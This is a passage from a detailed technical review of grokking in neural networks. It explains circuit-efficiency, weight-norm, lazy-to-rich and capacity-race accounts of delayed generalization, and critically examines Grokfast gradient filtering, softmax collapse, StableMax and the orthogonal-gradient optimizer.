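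The defect is also a poor predictor of when the network will generalize. For SCAN, Xu fitted the length of the warning as 0.149 t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network generalizes. When t is above about 39,000, the formula gives a warning longer than t itself, which is impossible, and the slowest SCAN run took about 115,000 steps. Artificially increasing the defect sped up generalization on SCAN and the parenthesis task but had no effect in modular arithmetic, where the defect may be only a symptom.

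### Why training would replace memorization

After training accuracy reaches 100%, the network can still lower its loss by raising the logits of the right answers, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the balance between these two forces favors the generalizing circuit. They write the total loss as:

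$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm.

For example, suppose memorizing the training set takes a norm of 10, and a generalizing circuit gives the same training logits with a norm of 5. The penalty is 50α for memorization and 12.5α for the generalizing circuit. Replacing memorization with the generalizing circuit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and removes three quarters of the penalty. Training therefore keeps shifting weight toward the generalizing circuit after training accuracy has reached 100%.

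In Varma and colleagues' explanation, the delay occurs because the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. If the network learned both equally fast, it would favor the efficient one from the beginning.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that is correct on all inputs and a memorizing one that is correct only on the training set. Training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, held-out loss fell after a delay. The delay disappeared when both tables strengthened at the same speed, and held-out loss never fell when the general table was less efficient. The simulation shows that a general solution that is more efficient but slower to strengthen is enough to produce grokking. It doesn't show that real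 networks meet these conditions, because the researchers built them in.

### The critical dataset size

A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, so its norm must grow with the training set. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for new examples and does not have to change. The efficiency account therefore predicts that memorization is more efficient than generalization for very small training sets and less efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

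To test the prediction, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and measured each kind of circuit separately. To isolate memorization, they gave the training examples random labels, so there was no pattern to generalize. For the generalizing circuit, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the Fourier components. At a fixed logit, the norm needed for memorization grew with the training set, while the norm needed for the generalizing circuit stayed the same. Results varied considerably between runs, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

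They then tested what happens to a generalizing network when its training set shrinks below the critical size. If memorization is more efficient below that size, further training should undo the generalization, an effect they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table and then continued training on a small part of it. Held-out accuracy collapsed. When they varied the size of the remaining set, final accuracy switched sharply between high and nearly zero around one particular size.

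Neural networks often forget old tasks when they train on new material, but these networks received no new examples. The account also predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, α, because α multiplies the penalty for both circuits. The accuracy curves for different values of α did almost coincide. Varma and colleagues made both predictions before running the experiment and found the same pattern on other tasks. These results are the best evidence for their account.

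The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker. Close to the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture and generalize only partly, though the theory does not require this. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six showed a delayed rise to middling accuracy, including one that reached 83%. Many others stayed on such a plateau for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training.

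These results also help explain the earlier failures. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of the table had about 2,550 examples, well above the critical size. According to the efficiency account, they would have generalized eventually if training had continued past 40,000 epochs.

The two papers explain the results for a smaller modulus differently. When trained on 30% of the table modulo 53, about 840 examples, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a small table is so easy to memorize that only strong weight decay favors the general solution. If Varma and colleagues are right that the strength of weight decay only affects how long the change takes, the networks with a weight decay of 1 would also have generalized with more training. Much longer runs at that setting would distinguish the two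 explanations.

Varma and colleagues do not know why networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks. Their efficiency account also relies on weight decay, although networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself somewhat favors efficient solutions and that weight decay adds to this preference. This would explain why less weight decay lengthens the delay without making it infinite, but they did not test the idea.

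### Weight size and slow features

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) put more emphasis on the overall size of the weights. According to a summary by Varma and colleagues, it produced grokking on tasks other than arithmetic by starting the networks with very large weights. Such a network fits its training set quickly but generalizes only after regularization has reduced the weight norm to a suitable range, the "Goldilocks zone".

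Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their own account. They think that large starting weights can slow the generalizing circuit on ordinary tasks, but that something else slows it in modular arithmetic, where networks grok from normal starting weights.

Ungrokking is hard to explain by weight norm alone, because the network has already generalized and only its training set changes. Power and colleagues also found that decaying the weights toward their starting values helped, though less than decaying them toward zero. So a smaller norm is probably part of the explanation, but it also matters which circuit the weights support.

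Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024). In lazy training, a network's weights move so little that its internal features barely change. Training mostly finds a new way to combine these features, which can be enough to fit the training set. In rich training, the features themselves change. On this account, the network first fits the training set with its initial features, and generalizes once it has learned features that suit the task. According to Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Kumar and colleagues showed that the delay depends on the scale of the network's outputs, how well the initial features fit the task, and the size of the dataset.

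In modular addition, the circular embedding is the kind of feature a network would have to learn, so the lazy-to-rich account fits the circuit analysis fairly well. The account also does not depend on weight decay, because a network can learn features slowly without any penalty on its weights.

### A model that groks without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyzed a model simple enough to show exactly how this can happen. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and a core feature equal to εy, where ε is small. The core feature always reveals the label, but only faintly. Each example also has d nuisance features, random numbers unrelated to the label. The model's output is:

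$$f(x) = uv\,x_{\text{core}} + w \cdot z$$

Here z contains the nuisance features, and u, v and the entries of w are the weights. With nearly as many nuisance features as training examples, the model can find chance patterns that fit almost all the training labels. It does this quickly, while the contribution of the core feature, θ = εuv, grows slowly:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta) - 2\lambda\theta$$

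Here q is the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features cannot fit, and λ is the weight decay. Without weight decay, θ follows an S-shaped curve up to 1. Held-out accuracy depends on the ratio of θ to the size of w, so it rises late, when the core feature has taken over from the nuisance features.

A signal one-tenth as strong makes the delay ten times as long. The starting value matters much less. Starting θ at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 makes the rise to 0.9 take only about 1.7 times as long.

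The growth is slow because θ comes from a product of two weights, u and v. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. Varma and colleagues also used a product of two weights to slow down the generalizing table in their simulation. He and colleagues derived a similar growth rule for the frequencies in modular addition, which may be why Fourier circuits take so long to form. He and colleagues mostly trained on the full table, so their work explains the slow growth but not the delay itself.

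In this model, weight decay only slows the growth of θ. If the weight decay λ is at least εq, the core feature disappears and the model never generalizes. With ε = 0.01 and 360 nuisance features for 400 examples, q is about 0.1, so a weight decay of 0.001 is enough to prevent generalization. In simulations at those settings, the model did not reach 95% held-out accuracy. With a signal ten times stronger, it reached that accuracy at every weight decay that Gning and Dohmatob plotted.

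Nanda and colleagues found the reverse in transformers, where more weight decay shortened the delay. The model shows that slow feature learning can cause grokking by itself, but modular addition in a transformer evidently involves something more.

Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW may regularize networks even without weight decay. Thilak and colleagues (2022) observed grokking without weight decay in networks whose training had repeated bursts of instability, which they call slingshots. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these bursts favor simpler solutions, but many of their networks grokked without any. Networks without weight decay can also stop learning entirely because of the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues describe, so a failure to grok is weak evidence that a network had no tendency to generalize.

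### A formula for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the weight-norm idea into a formula. They assume that the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the generalizing one and that the delay is the time weight decay takes to close the gap. Since the norm shrinks by a roughly constant fraction per step, this time depends on the logarithm of the ratio:

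$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

The network memorizes at step T_mem and generalizes at step T_grok, and the norms are those at memorization and after grokking. The rate γ is proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, so doubling either one should halve the delay. Doubling the ratio of squared norms should add only a fixed amount, about 500 steps at the value of γ that Truong and colleagues measured.

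Across 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate much as the formula predicts. Inverse scaling accounted for 97% of the variation with weight decay and 92% of the variation with learning rate. The 15 runs on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among a few hidden bits is even or odd, had no delay. The formula predicts this, because the norm in those runs was larger at the end of training than at memorization.

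The formula is much worse at distinguishing between runs with the same settings. In ten such runs on addition modulo 97, it gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, while the actual average was 1,000. The correlation between the calculated and actual delays was about zero. The formula uses the final norm and a shrinkage rate fitted to each run, so these values are not forecasts. Truong and colleagues also give a procedure that uses only information available once the network has memorized the training data, and its average error was about 35%.

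They also conclude that AdamW shrinks the norm faster than weight decay alone would, but this appears to be wrong. At their settings, weight decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step, which reduces the squared norm by about 0.2%. They measured 0.14%, so the gradients were slowing the shrinkage.

A larger problem is that the derivation treats the training loss as zero after memorization, so that only weight decay moves the weights. Weight decay alone would shrink all the weights of a memorizing network by the same fraction, which would leave its answers much the same but lower its confidence in them. Something else has to build the generalizing circuit while the norm falls, and the formula holds only if that circuit is ready when the norm is low enough. The formula also gives an infinite delay at zero weight decay, which conflicts with the division run of Power and colleagues. It is best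 read as a description of how the delay scales when weight decay is the slowest part of the process.

### A race between memorizing and generalizing

Song and Ye tested whether grokking begins once a network is large enough to memorize its training set, and found that networks somewhat above the estimated size still generalized without delay. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various primes. Using random-label data, they estimated that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the table modulo 97 has 4,656 equations with about 6.6 bits per answer, so memorizing it should take about 39,000 weights.

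One explanation for the delay is a race between memorization and generalization. The memorization time is the number of epochs a network needs to fit a random-label dataset of the same size. The generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% held-out accuracy on the real task. Small networks generalize before they could memorize. As networks get larger, both times fall, but memorization time falls more. Beyond a certain size, the network memorizes first and generalizes later.

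Memorization time depended mainly on what fraction of a network's capacity the labels filled. In the fits, memorization took thousands of epochs when the labels filled half the capacity and a few dozen or fewer when they filled a tenth.

For ten primes between 97 and 139, the network size at which the two times cross correlated closely with the size at which all ten runs began to show a delay (rank correlation 0.988). The delay typically began about 32% below the crossing size, but this offset changed with the task and training settings, so the method has to be recalibrated for each. Generalization time is also an imperfect measure, since the network may be memorizing at the same time. Tests with different starting weight sizes, which could have connected this work to the weight-norm account, were inconclusive.

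Song and Ye used the same approach to predict that no network of any size should show a consistent delay above a prime of about 168. The dataset grows roughly with the square of the prime, which slows memorization, and above that limit the fitted curves no longer cross. They did find consistent delays at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. This is a fairly good result for an extrapolation, since their uncertainty range for the limit was 149 to 193. The immediate generalization that Nanda and colleagues saw at 401 also fits, although their architecture and training fraction were different.

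Song and Ye's results suggest that the delay is partly caused by something that happens before it begins. Circuit efficiency can explain why a network eventually stops relying on memorization, but a network that generalizes quickly enough never relies on it.

### What each explanation implies for training

More than one of these causes can operate in the same network. They suggest different ways to shorten the delay.

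| Proposed cause | Intervention it implies |
|---|---|
| Weight decay is slow to remove the memorized answers | Increase the weight decay or the learning rate |
| Memorization is almost as efficient as the generalizing circuit | Enlarge the training set |
| The weights are too large for the network to generalize | Start with smaller weights, or limit their norm during training |
| The network fits its examples before its features change | Scale down the outputs, or start with features that suit the task |
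| The generalizing circuit grows slowly from a weak start | Amplify the parts of the gradient that build it |
| The network memorizes faster than it generalizes | Use a smaller network or a larger training set |

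## How does gradient filtering speed up grokking?

Gradient filtering adds a smoothed average of past gradients to the current gradient before the optimizer uses it. Lee and colleagues introduced the method as Grokfast and reported that it made a small transformer generalize 50 times sooner on modular multiplication. The method is meant to amplify the part of the gradient that builds the general solution. Lee and colleagues separated that part from the rest by how slowly it changes, without using the circuit analyses.

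### Slow and fast gradients

Lee and colleagues treat each weight's sequence of gradients during training as a signal over time, with one sample per step. A Fourier transform can split this signal into slow and fast waves. These waves run over training steps and are unrelated to the key frequencies of the modular-addition circuit, which are waves over the numbers being added.

Lee and colleagues wanted to speed up a run in which training accuracy rose within a few hundred steps but held-out accuracy rose only after tens of thousands. They inferred that the weight updates have a fast-changing component that leads to overfitting and a slow-changing component that leads to generalization. If that is right, amplifying the slow component should make the model generalize sooner.

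The idea is plausible for training in batches. The run used 512 of about 4,700 equations per step, so a full pass took around nine steps. The part of the gradient that helps only with the equations in one batch varies from step to step, while the part that comes from a pattern shared by all the equations pushes the weights the same way in nearly every batch.

But memorization can also produce slow gradients, because the gradient that raises the logits of memorized answers is steady. Lee and colleagues did not measure what the network learns from the slow gradients, for instance by tracking restricted loss. Their evidence for the hypothesis is that training speeds up when they amplify the slow gradients.

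### The two filters

The first version, Grokfast-MA, uses a moving average of the last w gradients:

$$\hat g_t = g_t + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} g_{t-i}$$

Here g_t is the gradient at step t and λ sets the strength of the filter. The optimizer uses ĝ_t in place of g_t and is otherwise unchanged.

This version stores w past gradients for every weight. With w = 100 and 423,000 weights at four bytes each, the gradients take up 169 megabytes, which matches the measured rise in memory from 290 to 458 megabytes. A network with a billion weights would need 400 gigabytes to store them. Each step also took about 2.4 times as long.

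The second version, Grokfast-EMA, uses an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number per weight:

$$\mu_t = \alpha\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,g_t \qquad \hat g_t = g_t + \lambda\,\mu_t$$

A gradient from k steps ago has weight (1 − α)αᵏ in the average. With α = 0.98, the average has a memory of about 1/(1 − α) = 50 steps. This version added only four megabytes and no measurable time per step. The paper's pseudocode starts the average at the network's initial weights, probably by mistake, since Lee and colleagues' code starts it at the first gradient.

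The main experiment with this version used α = 0.98 and λ = 2. If a weight's gradient is constant, the average settles at that same value, and the filter multiplies the gradient by 1 + 2 = 3. If the gradient flips sign at every step, the average almost cancels, and the multiplier is 1 + 2 × 0.02/1.98, or about 1.02. For a wave that repeats every P steps, the multiplier is:

$$\left|\,1 + \frac{\lambda(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha e^{-i\omega}}\right| \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{P}$$

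| Gradient | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3 |
| Repeats every 1,000 steps | 2.88 |
| Repeats every 300 steps | 2.21 |
| Repeats every 100 steps | 1.34 |
| Repeats every 10 steps | 1.02 |
| Flips sign every step | 1.02 |

The filter therefore leaves fast changes almost untouched and strongly amplifies only changes that last for hundreds of steps. Lee and colleagues based their initial cutoff on the speed-up they wanted. Earlier work had found that generalization took about 100 times as long as fitting, so they tried a window of 100 steps, or an α for which α¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.1, and then searched nearby values.

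### How filtering differs from momentum

Many optimizers already average gradients. Gradient descent with momentum moves the weights along a running average of the gradients instead of along the current gradient. Grokfast adds the running average to the current gradient and passes the sum to an optimizer, which may have momentum of its own.

Lee and colleagues note that their formula resembles Nesterov momentum, which also combines the current gradient with an average. With plain gradient descent, the two methods are the same. Their formula for Nesterov momentum gives exactly the same steps as the exponential filter above if the momentum is 0.98 and the dampening constant, which scales down each new gradient, is about 0.96.

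Anything new must therefore come from combining the filter with an optimizer such as Adam, the forerunner of AdamW. Like AdamW, Adam divides a running average of the gradient, here over about 10 steps, by the gradient's recent size. Grokfast changes the gradient before Adam calculates either quantity. Adam therefore computes its averages on top of another average, as *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) points out.

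For example, suppose a weight's gradient has a steady part of 1 and random noise with a typical size of 10. Adam moves the weight in the steady direction by roughly 1/√(1² + 10²), or 0.10, times the learning rate. With the filter, the steady part grows to 3 and the noise to only about 10.6, so the weight moves by 0.27 times the learning rate, which is 2.7 times as fast. If the gradient had no noise, the filter would make no difference, because Adam would divide by the larger gradient and take the same step. With Adam, filtering therefore mostly helps weights whose steady gradient is small compared with the noise.

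Lee and colleagues prove that, for linear optimizers, filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the optimizer's updates. Linear optimizers compute each update as a weighted sum of past gradients, and they include gradient descent with ordinary or Nesterov momentum. All the experiments in the paper used Adam or AdamW, which are not linear because they divide by the recent gradient size. Lee and colleagues say that their experiments confirm the equivalence for these optimizers too. The experiments show that filtering the gradients can shorten the delay before generalization, but they don't compare it with filtering the updates.

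The paper also lacks the most natural control, Adam with a longer gradient average. Raising Adam's averaging constant from 0.9 to 0.98 would give it the same 50-step memory as the filter. The developer of an independent software package for Lee and colleagues' method wondered why they hadn't compared it with NAdam, a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum.

### Results on modular multiplication

Lee and colleagues ran their main experiment on multiplication modulo 97, with half of the table as the training set. They trained the same kind of transformer as Power and colleagues, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Without the filter, the network took 39,890 steps to reach 95% held-out accuracy, about 97 times as many as it took to fit the training set.

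A search over four strengths and seven window lengths found that the moving-average filter worked best with a strength of λ = 5 and a window of 100 steps. With these settings, the network reached 95% at step 2,940. Increasing either the strength or the window length beyond its best value slowed training again.

Turning on the filter at step 500, after the network had fitted its training set, made training faster still, and the network reached 95% at step 1,920. This suggests that amplifying slow gradients is less useful while the network is still memorizing, although the difference between 2,940 and 1,920 steps is small compared with the variation Manir and Rupa found between identical runs on modular addition.

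They also tried replacing the gradient with its slow part instead of adding the two together. The network never converged when they switched at step 500, and training was much slower and unstable when they used the slow part alone from the start. The fast part is therefore not just an overfitting signal that training can do without. One likely reason for these poor results is that gradients averaged over 100 steps have a mean age of about 50 steps, so corrections come too late.

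The table gives the main results, including those for the exponential filter and for weight decay.

| Filter | Weight decay | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39,890 | 1 |
| None | 0.01 | Unstable | – |
| Moving average | 0 | 2,940 | 13.57 |
| Moving average, from step 500 | 0 | 1,920 | 20.78 |
| Slow part only, from step 500 | 0 | Did not converge | – |
| Moving average | 0.01 | 790 | 50.49 |
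| Exponential, best strength λ | 0 | 8,400 | 4.75 |
| Exponential, best memory α | 0 | 4,650 | 8.58 |
| Exponential | 0.005 | 910 | 43.84 |

The moving-average filter needs the fewest steps, but each step takes longer. On a single graphics card, the baseline took 5,984 seconds to reach 95%, the moving-average filter 292 seconds and the exponential filter 137 seconds.

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment from five sets of starting weights to measure how far the weights moved, but they do not give the spread of the step counts. They report that the baseline's final weights were 16 times as far from the starting point as the filtered network's, and conclude that Grokfast leads to a nearby solution.

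This comparison has two problems. For the filtered network, the average distance from start to finish (35.8) exceeds the sum of the distances from start to overfitting (7.7) and from overfitting to finish (15.3), which is impossible. The numbers would make sense as squared distances, and then the true ratio would be about 4. The filtered network also had weight decay and the baseline did not, which could account for much of the difference.

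### The fifty-fold figure

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues attribute the 50-fold speed-up to a few lines of code that amplify slow gradients. That figure is the baseline's 39,890 steps divided by the 790 steps needed with both the filter and a weight decay of 0.01. The body of the paper reports the same result as 3.72 times faster than the filter without weight decay, which took 2,940 steps (2,940/3.72 ≈ 790). The baseline had no weight decay either; in the run commands that Lee and colleagues published, only the filtered run sets one.

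The headline figure is thus the product of a 13.57-fold gain from the filter and a 3.72-fold gain from adding weight decay. Weight decay matters even more for the exponential filter, which alone gives at most an 8.58-fold gain in the reported runs but reaches 43.84-fold with weight decay.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the role of weight decay in the body of the paper, describing its effect with the filter as "synergistic". They justify the comparison on the grounds that the same weight decay without the filter made training unstable. If so, weight decay alone cannot explain the result at that setting, and the filter may be valuable partly because it keeps training stable with a useful amount of weight decay.

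However, the paper tests weight decay without the filter at only one value, and the same value does not have the same strength with and without the filter. The paper lists Adam, not AdamW, as the optimizer for this task. Adam adds the weight-decay term to the gradient and rescales the two together. Gradients are tiny after the network has fitted its training set, so even a weight decay of 0.01 can make up much of each step. This could be why training became unstable.

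With λ = 5, the filter makes a steady gradient six times as large before Adam adds the weight-decay term, so weight decay has only about a sixth of its usual strength relative to that gradient. A fairer baseline would have used a weight decay of about 0.002 or, better, the best value from a search like the one used to tune the filter.

Weight decay alone can greatly change how long a network takes to generalize. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports on networks trained on addition and multiplication together, using AdamW and the same learning rate and batch size as in the Grokfast experiment. They took about 98,000 steps to generalize at a weight decay of 0.1 and about 13,000 at 1.0, and never generalized without weight decay.

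In a forum post, *a simple method for accelerating grokking*, a programmer called the 50-fold comparison "apples to oranges". The programmer's baseline with weight decay took about 2,000 steps, which would reduce the gain from 50-fold to about 2.5-fold. This estimate is rough because the baseline came from different code, and the post doesn't report its settings or the variation between runs.

In *Delayed Compression*, vuciv used a modified copy of the Grokfast code to test four arithmetic operations. After a search for the best settings, Grokfast reached 95% after 710 steps on multiplication, 1,190 on subtraction and 1,300 on addition, but did not reach it on division within the limit of 2,000 steps. Multiplication, the only operation in the paper by Lee and colleagues, was therefore the most favorable of the four. Vuciv was promoting a competing method, but the modified copy does not seem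 to have put Grokfast at a disadvantage, because its multiplication result is close to, and somewhat better than, the 910 steps in the original paper.

The need for such searches is a practical drawback. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, which proposes a competing method, describes Grokfast as a heuristic that has no guarantees and requires time-consuming tuning for each task. Lee and colleagues recommend λ from 0.1 to 5 and α from 0.8 to 0.99. This range of α gives the filter a memory of 5 to 100 steps.

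### Images, molecules and film reviews

Lee and colleagues also tested the exponential filter on three tasks outside arithmetic, using setups from *Omnigrok*. Networks do not normally grok on these tasks, so the setups combine large starting weights with very small training sets. *Omnigrok* describes the setup as slightly nonstandard and grokking on these datasets as relatively weak.

| | MNIST | QM9 | IMDb |
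|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognize handwritten digits | Predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule | Classify film reviews as positive or negative |
| Network | Three-layer plain network | Graph convolutional network | Two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network |
| Data | 1,000 training images | 100 molecules, half held out | 1,000 reviews, a quarter held out |
| Starting weights | 8 times the usual size | 3 times the usual size | Larger than usual |
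| Filter | α = 0.8, λ = 0.1 | α = 0.9, λ = 1 | α = 0.98, λ = 2 |
| Weight decay with the filter | 2.0 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| Without Grokfast | 44,022 steps | Lowest held-out loss 0.00659 | Best held-out accuracy 84% |
| With Grokfast | 2,001 steps | Lowest held-out loss 0.00348 | Best held-out accuracy 90% |

On MNIST, the delay was 22 times shorter, and final accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The step counts in the paper's table of compute use are labeled as steps to 95% held-out accuracy, but neither network reached 95%. The accuracy plot marks a threshold of 85%.

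The filter probably contributed little to this result. At λ = 0.1, it multiplies a constant gradient by only 1.1. The filtered run also used a weight decay of 2.0, while the baseline command from Lee and colleagues left it at the software library's default of 0.01. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 2.0 shrinks every weight by 0.2% per step. If nothing else affected their size, weights that started 8 times too large would return to normal after about 1,040 steps. At the default weight decay, this would take 200 times as long. *Omnigrok* attributes the delay in such networks to their large starting weights, so the higher weight decay could produce most of the speed-up.

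A later retest on MNIST fits this reading. *GrokAlign* (2025) ran several methods from ten sets of starting weights each and measured the time to 85% accuracy. Grokfast gave a modest improvement with squared error, the loss that Lee and colleagues had used, and was ineffective with cross-entropy. The paper's own method, also called GrokAlign, needed 7.56 times fewer steps than the baseline with cross-entropy. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) likewise found that GrokAlign gave a larger speed-up than Grokfast and the other methods tested on MNIST and three toy tasks.

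On the other two datasets, the final results improved more than the speed. Accuracy on IMDb rose from 84% to 90%, but that is a difference of only 15 reviews in a held-out set of 250, and the filtered run again used very strong weight decay. QM9 is better evidence for the filter because the weight decay was only 0.01, but the held-out set had just 50 molecules.

Lee and colleagues write that their method applies to language, referring to the IMDb experiment. In that experiment, a network with a vocabulary of about 1,000 common words classified each review as positive or negative. The paper does not include a language-model pretraining run. In all four tasks, the network trained repeatedly on a dataset small enough to memorize.

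## What other changes to training shorten the delay?

Besides filtering gradients, researchers have shortened the delay by preventing rounding errors, by making networks learn at the same speed in every direction, and by starting them with better features. Most of these researchers used modular arithmetic as a convenient test and did not design their methods around the circuit analyses.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

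Neural networks commonly use float32, a number format with about seven significant digits. The next float32 number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding 0.00000003 to 1 gives exactly 1. Prieto and colleagues argue that such rounding errors are often why networks fail to grok without weight decay.

For example, suppose a network chooses among three answers and gives the right one a logit of 18 and the others 0. Software usually subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, so the sum in the softmax is 1 + 2e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.00000003, which rounds to 1 in float32.

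| | Exact arithmetic | float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for the right answer's logit | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong answer's logit | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The example no longer pushes the right answer's logit up. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

Logits get this large because a network that has fitted its training set can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same factor, which leaves its answers unchanged. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, increasing every weight by 10% multiplies the logits by 1.1³, or about 1.33. In their experiments, soon after the networks had fitted the training set, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights. For the output layers, the cosine similarity between the update and the weights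 reached 0.9, where 1 would mean pure scaling.

One experiment tested the effect of rounding on a plain network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 60% or 70% of the addition table as training data, held-out accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when softmax collapse began. Computing the softmax in float64, which has about 16 significant digits, delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further. With 40% of the table, the network made no progress with or without float64.

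In a more direct test, Prieto and colleagues took a float64 network that was already generalizing and removed the gradient for the right answers from epoch 6,000 onward. Held-out accuracy stopped improving, so losing this part of the gradient is enough to stop generalization.

### StableMax

StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad P(\text{answer } k) = \frac{s(z_k)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}$$

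In the example above, the right answer's probability is now 19/21, or about 90%, so its gradient is far from zero. If the wrong logits stayed at 0, the right answer's logit would have to reach about 66 million to bring the probability as close to 1 as before.

With StableMax and no regularization, the same kind of network generalized on sparse parity and on addition and multiplication modulo 113, trained on 40% of the table for the two arithmetic tasks. StableMax thus allows grokking where it would otherwise fail, but generalization still came long after the network fit its training set.

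The weight norm increased substantially during these runs, so grokking does not require it to shrink. Prieto and colleagues also examined the output weights of a network trained on addition and found that a few frequencies dominated, much as in the network of Nanda and colleagues. They describe this check as very superficial, but it suggests that a sparse Fourier solution can form without weight decay. They used the circuit analysis only for this check, after they had designed the method.

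Preventing softmax collapse does not guarantee full generalization. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the right answer slightly below 1, prevented collapse, but the network generalized only partly. Prieto and colleagues attribute the partial generalization to a bias that label smoothing introduces.

### The orthogonal-gradient optimizer

Prieto and colleagues also designed an optimizer, ⊥Grad, that prevents the scaling itself. It removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights θ:

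$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−5, −5), a normal step mostly lengthens the weight vector. ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights and keeps the perpendicular part, (−0.8, 0.6), which has only 2% of the gradient's squared length. With plain gradient descent, a step perpendicular to the weights can never shorten the weight vector, so ⊥Grad does not work by shrinking the weights as weight decay does.

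With this version of gradient descent, a network reached 100% held-out accuracy on addition modulo 113 within 400 steps, with almost no delay after fitting its training set. Prieto and colleagues also compared ⊥Grad with AdamW at weight decays of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Increasing AdamW's weight decay up to 6 shortened the delay, but at 8 the network did not fully generalize. ⊥Grad was faster than AdamW at its best setting, 6. This comparison covers only one network and task, but its baseline is much stronger than the one used to calculate Grokfast's fifty-fold speedup.

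These results support an explanation of how weight decay works. Naïve loss minimization scales the weights up along their current direction, and weight decay shrinks them along the same direction. At first, the fall in cross-entropy outweighs the penalty for larger weights, a stage that ⊥Grad skips. Once the two balance, only changes in other directions can reduce the total loss, and the network starts to generalize.

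The same reasoning may explain why Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with an L1 penalty. Scaling changes large weights more than small ones, whereas an L1 penalty pushes every weight toward zero equally, so it may be too weak to limit the large ones.

On image classification, where networks do not normally grok, the benefits were small. ⊥Grad raised accuracy from 60.0% to 62.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the baseline. StableMax lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 69.3% to 65.9%.

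### Loss spikes that restart learning

Softmax collapse does not always end learning. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced the repeated loss spikes known as slingshots to the same rounding error.

In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits sum to zero. In the float32 column above, they sum to 3 × 10⁻⁸ because the right answer's contribution is missing. This small imbalance pushes the output weights for all answers in the same direction, opposite to the average of the features that feed into them. The features then drift away from the average output weight. The two drifts reinforce each other, so both averages grow exponentially.

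Eventually the right answer's lead on some example falls below the rounding threshold, about 16 in float32, and that example's gradient suddenly returns. By then Adam has been dividing by extremely small gradients for a long time, so it takes a much larger step. In the experiments, the typical update to an output weight jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004. The network's predictions became almost random, and the loss spiked.

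Two interventions eliminated the spikes, which supports this explanation. One computed only the loss in float64. The other subtracted the average gradient from each logit's gradient, which makes the gradients add up to zero again but does not otherwise improve precision.

Liu and colleagues also trained on division modulo 97 without weight decay. Each spike coincided with a step up in held-out accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that spikes move the network out of a region where it has stopped learning, but the timing alone does not prove that the spikes cause the improvement. Something similar may have happened in Power and colleagues' division run, which also had no weight decay.

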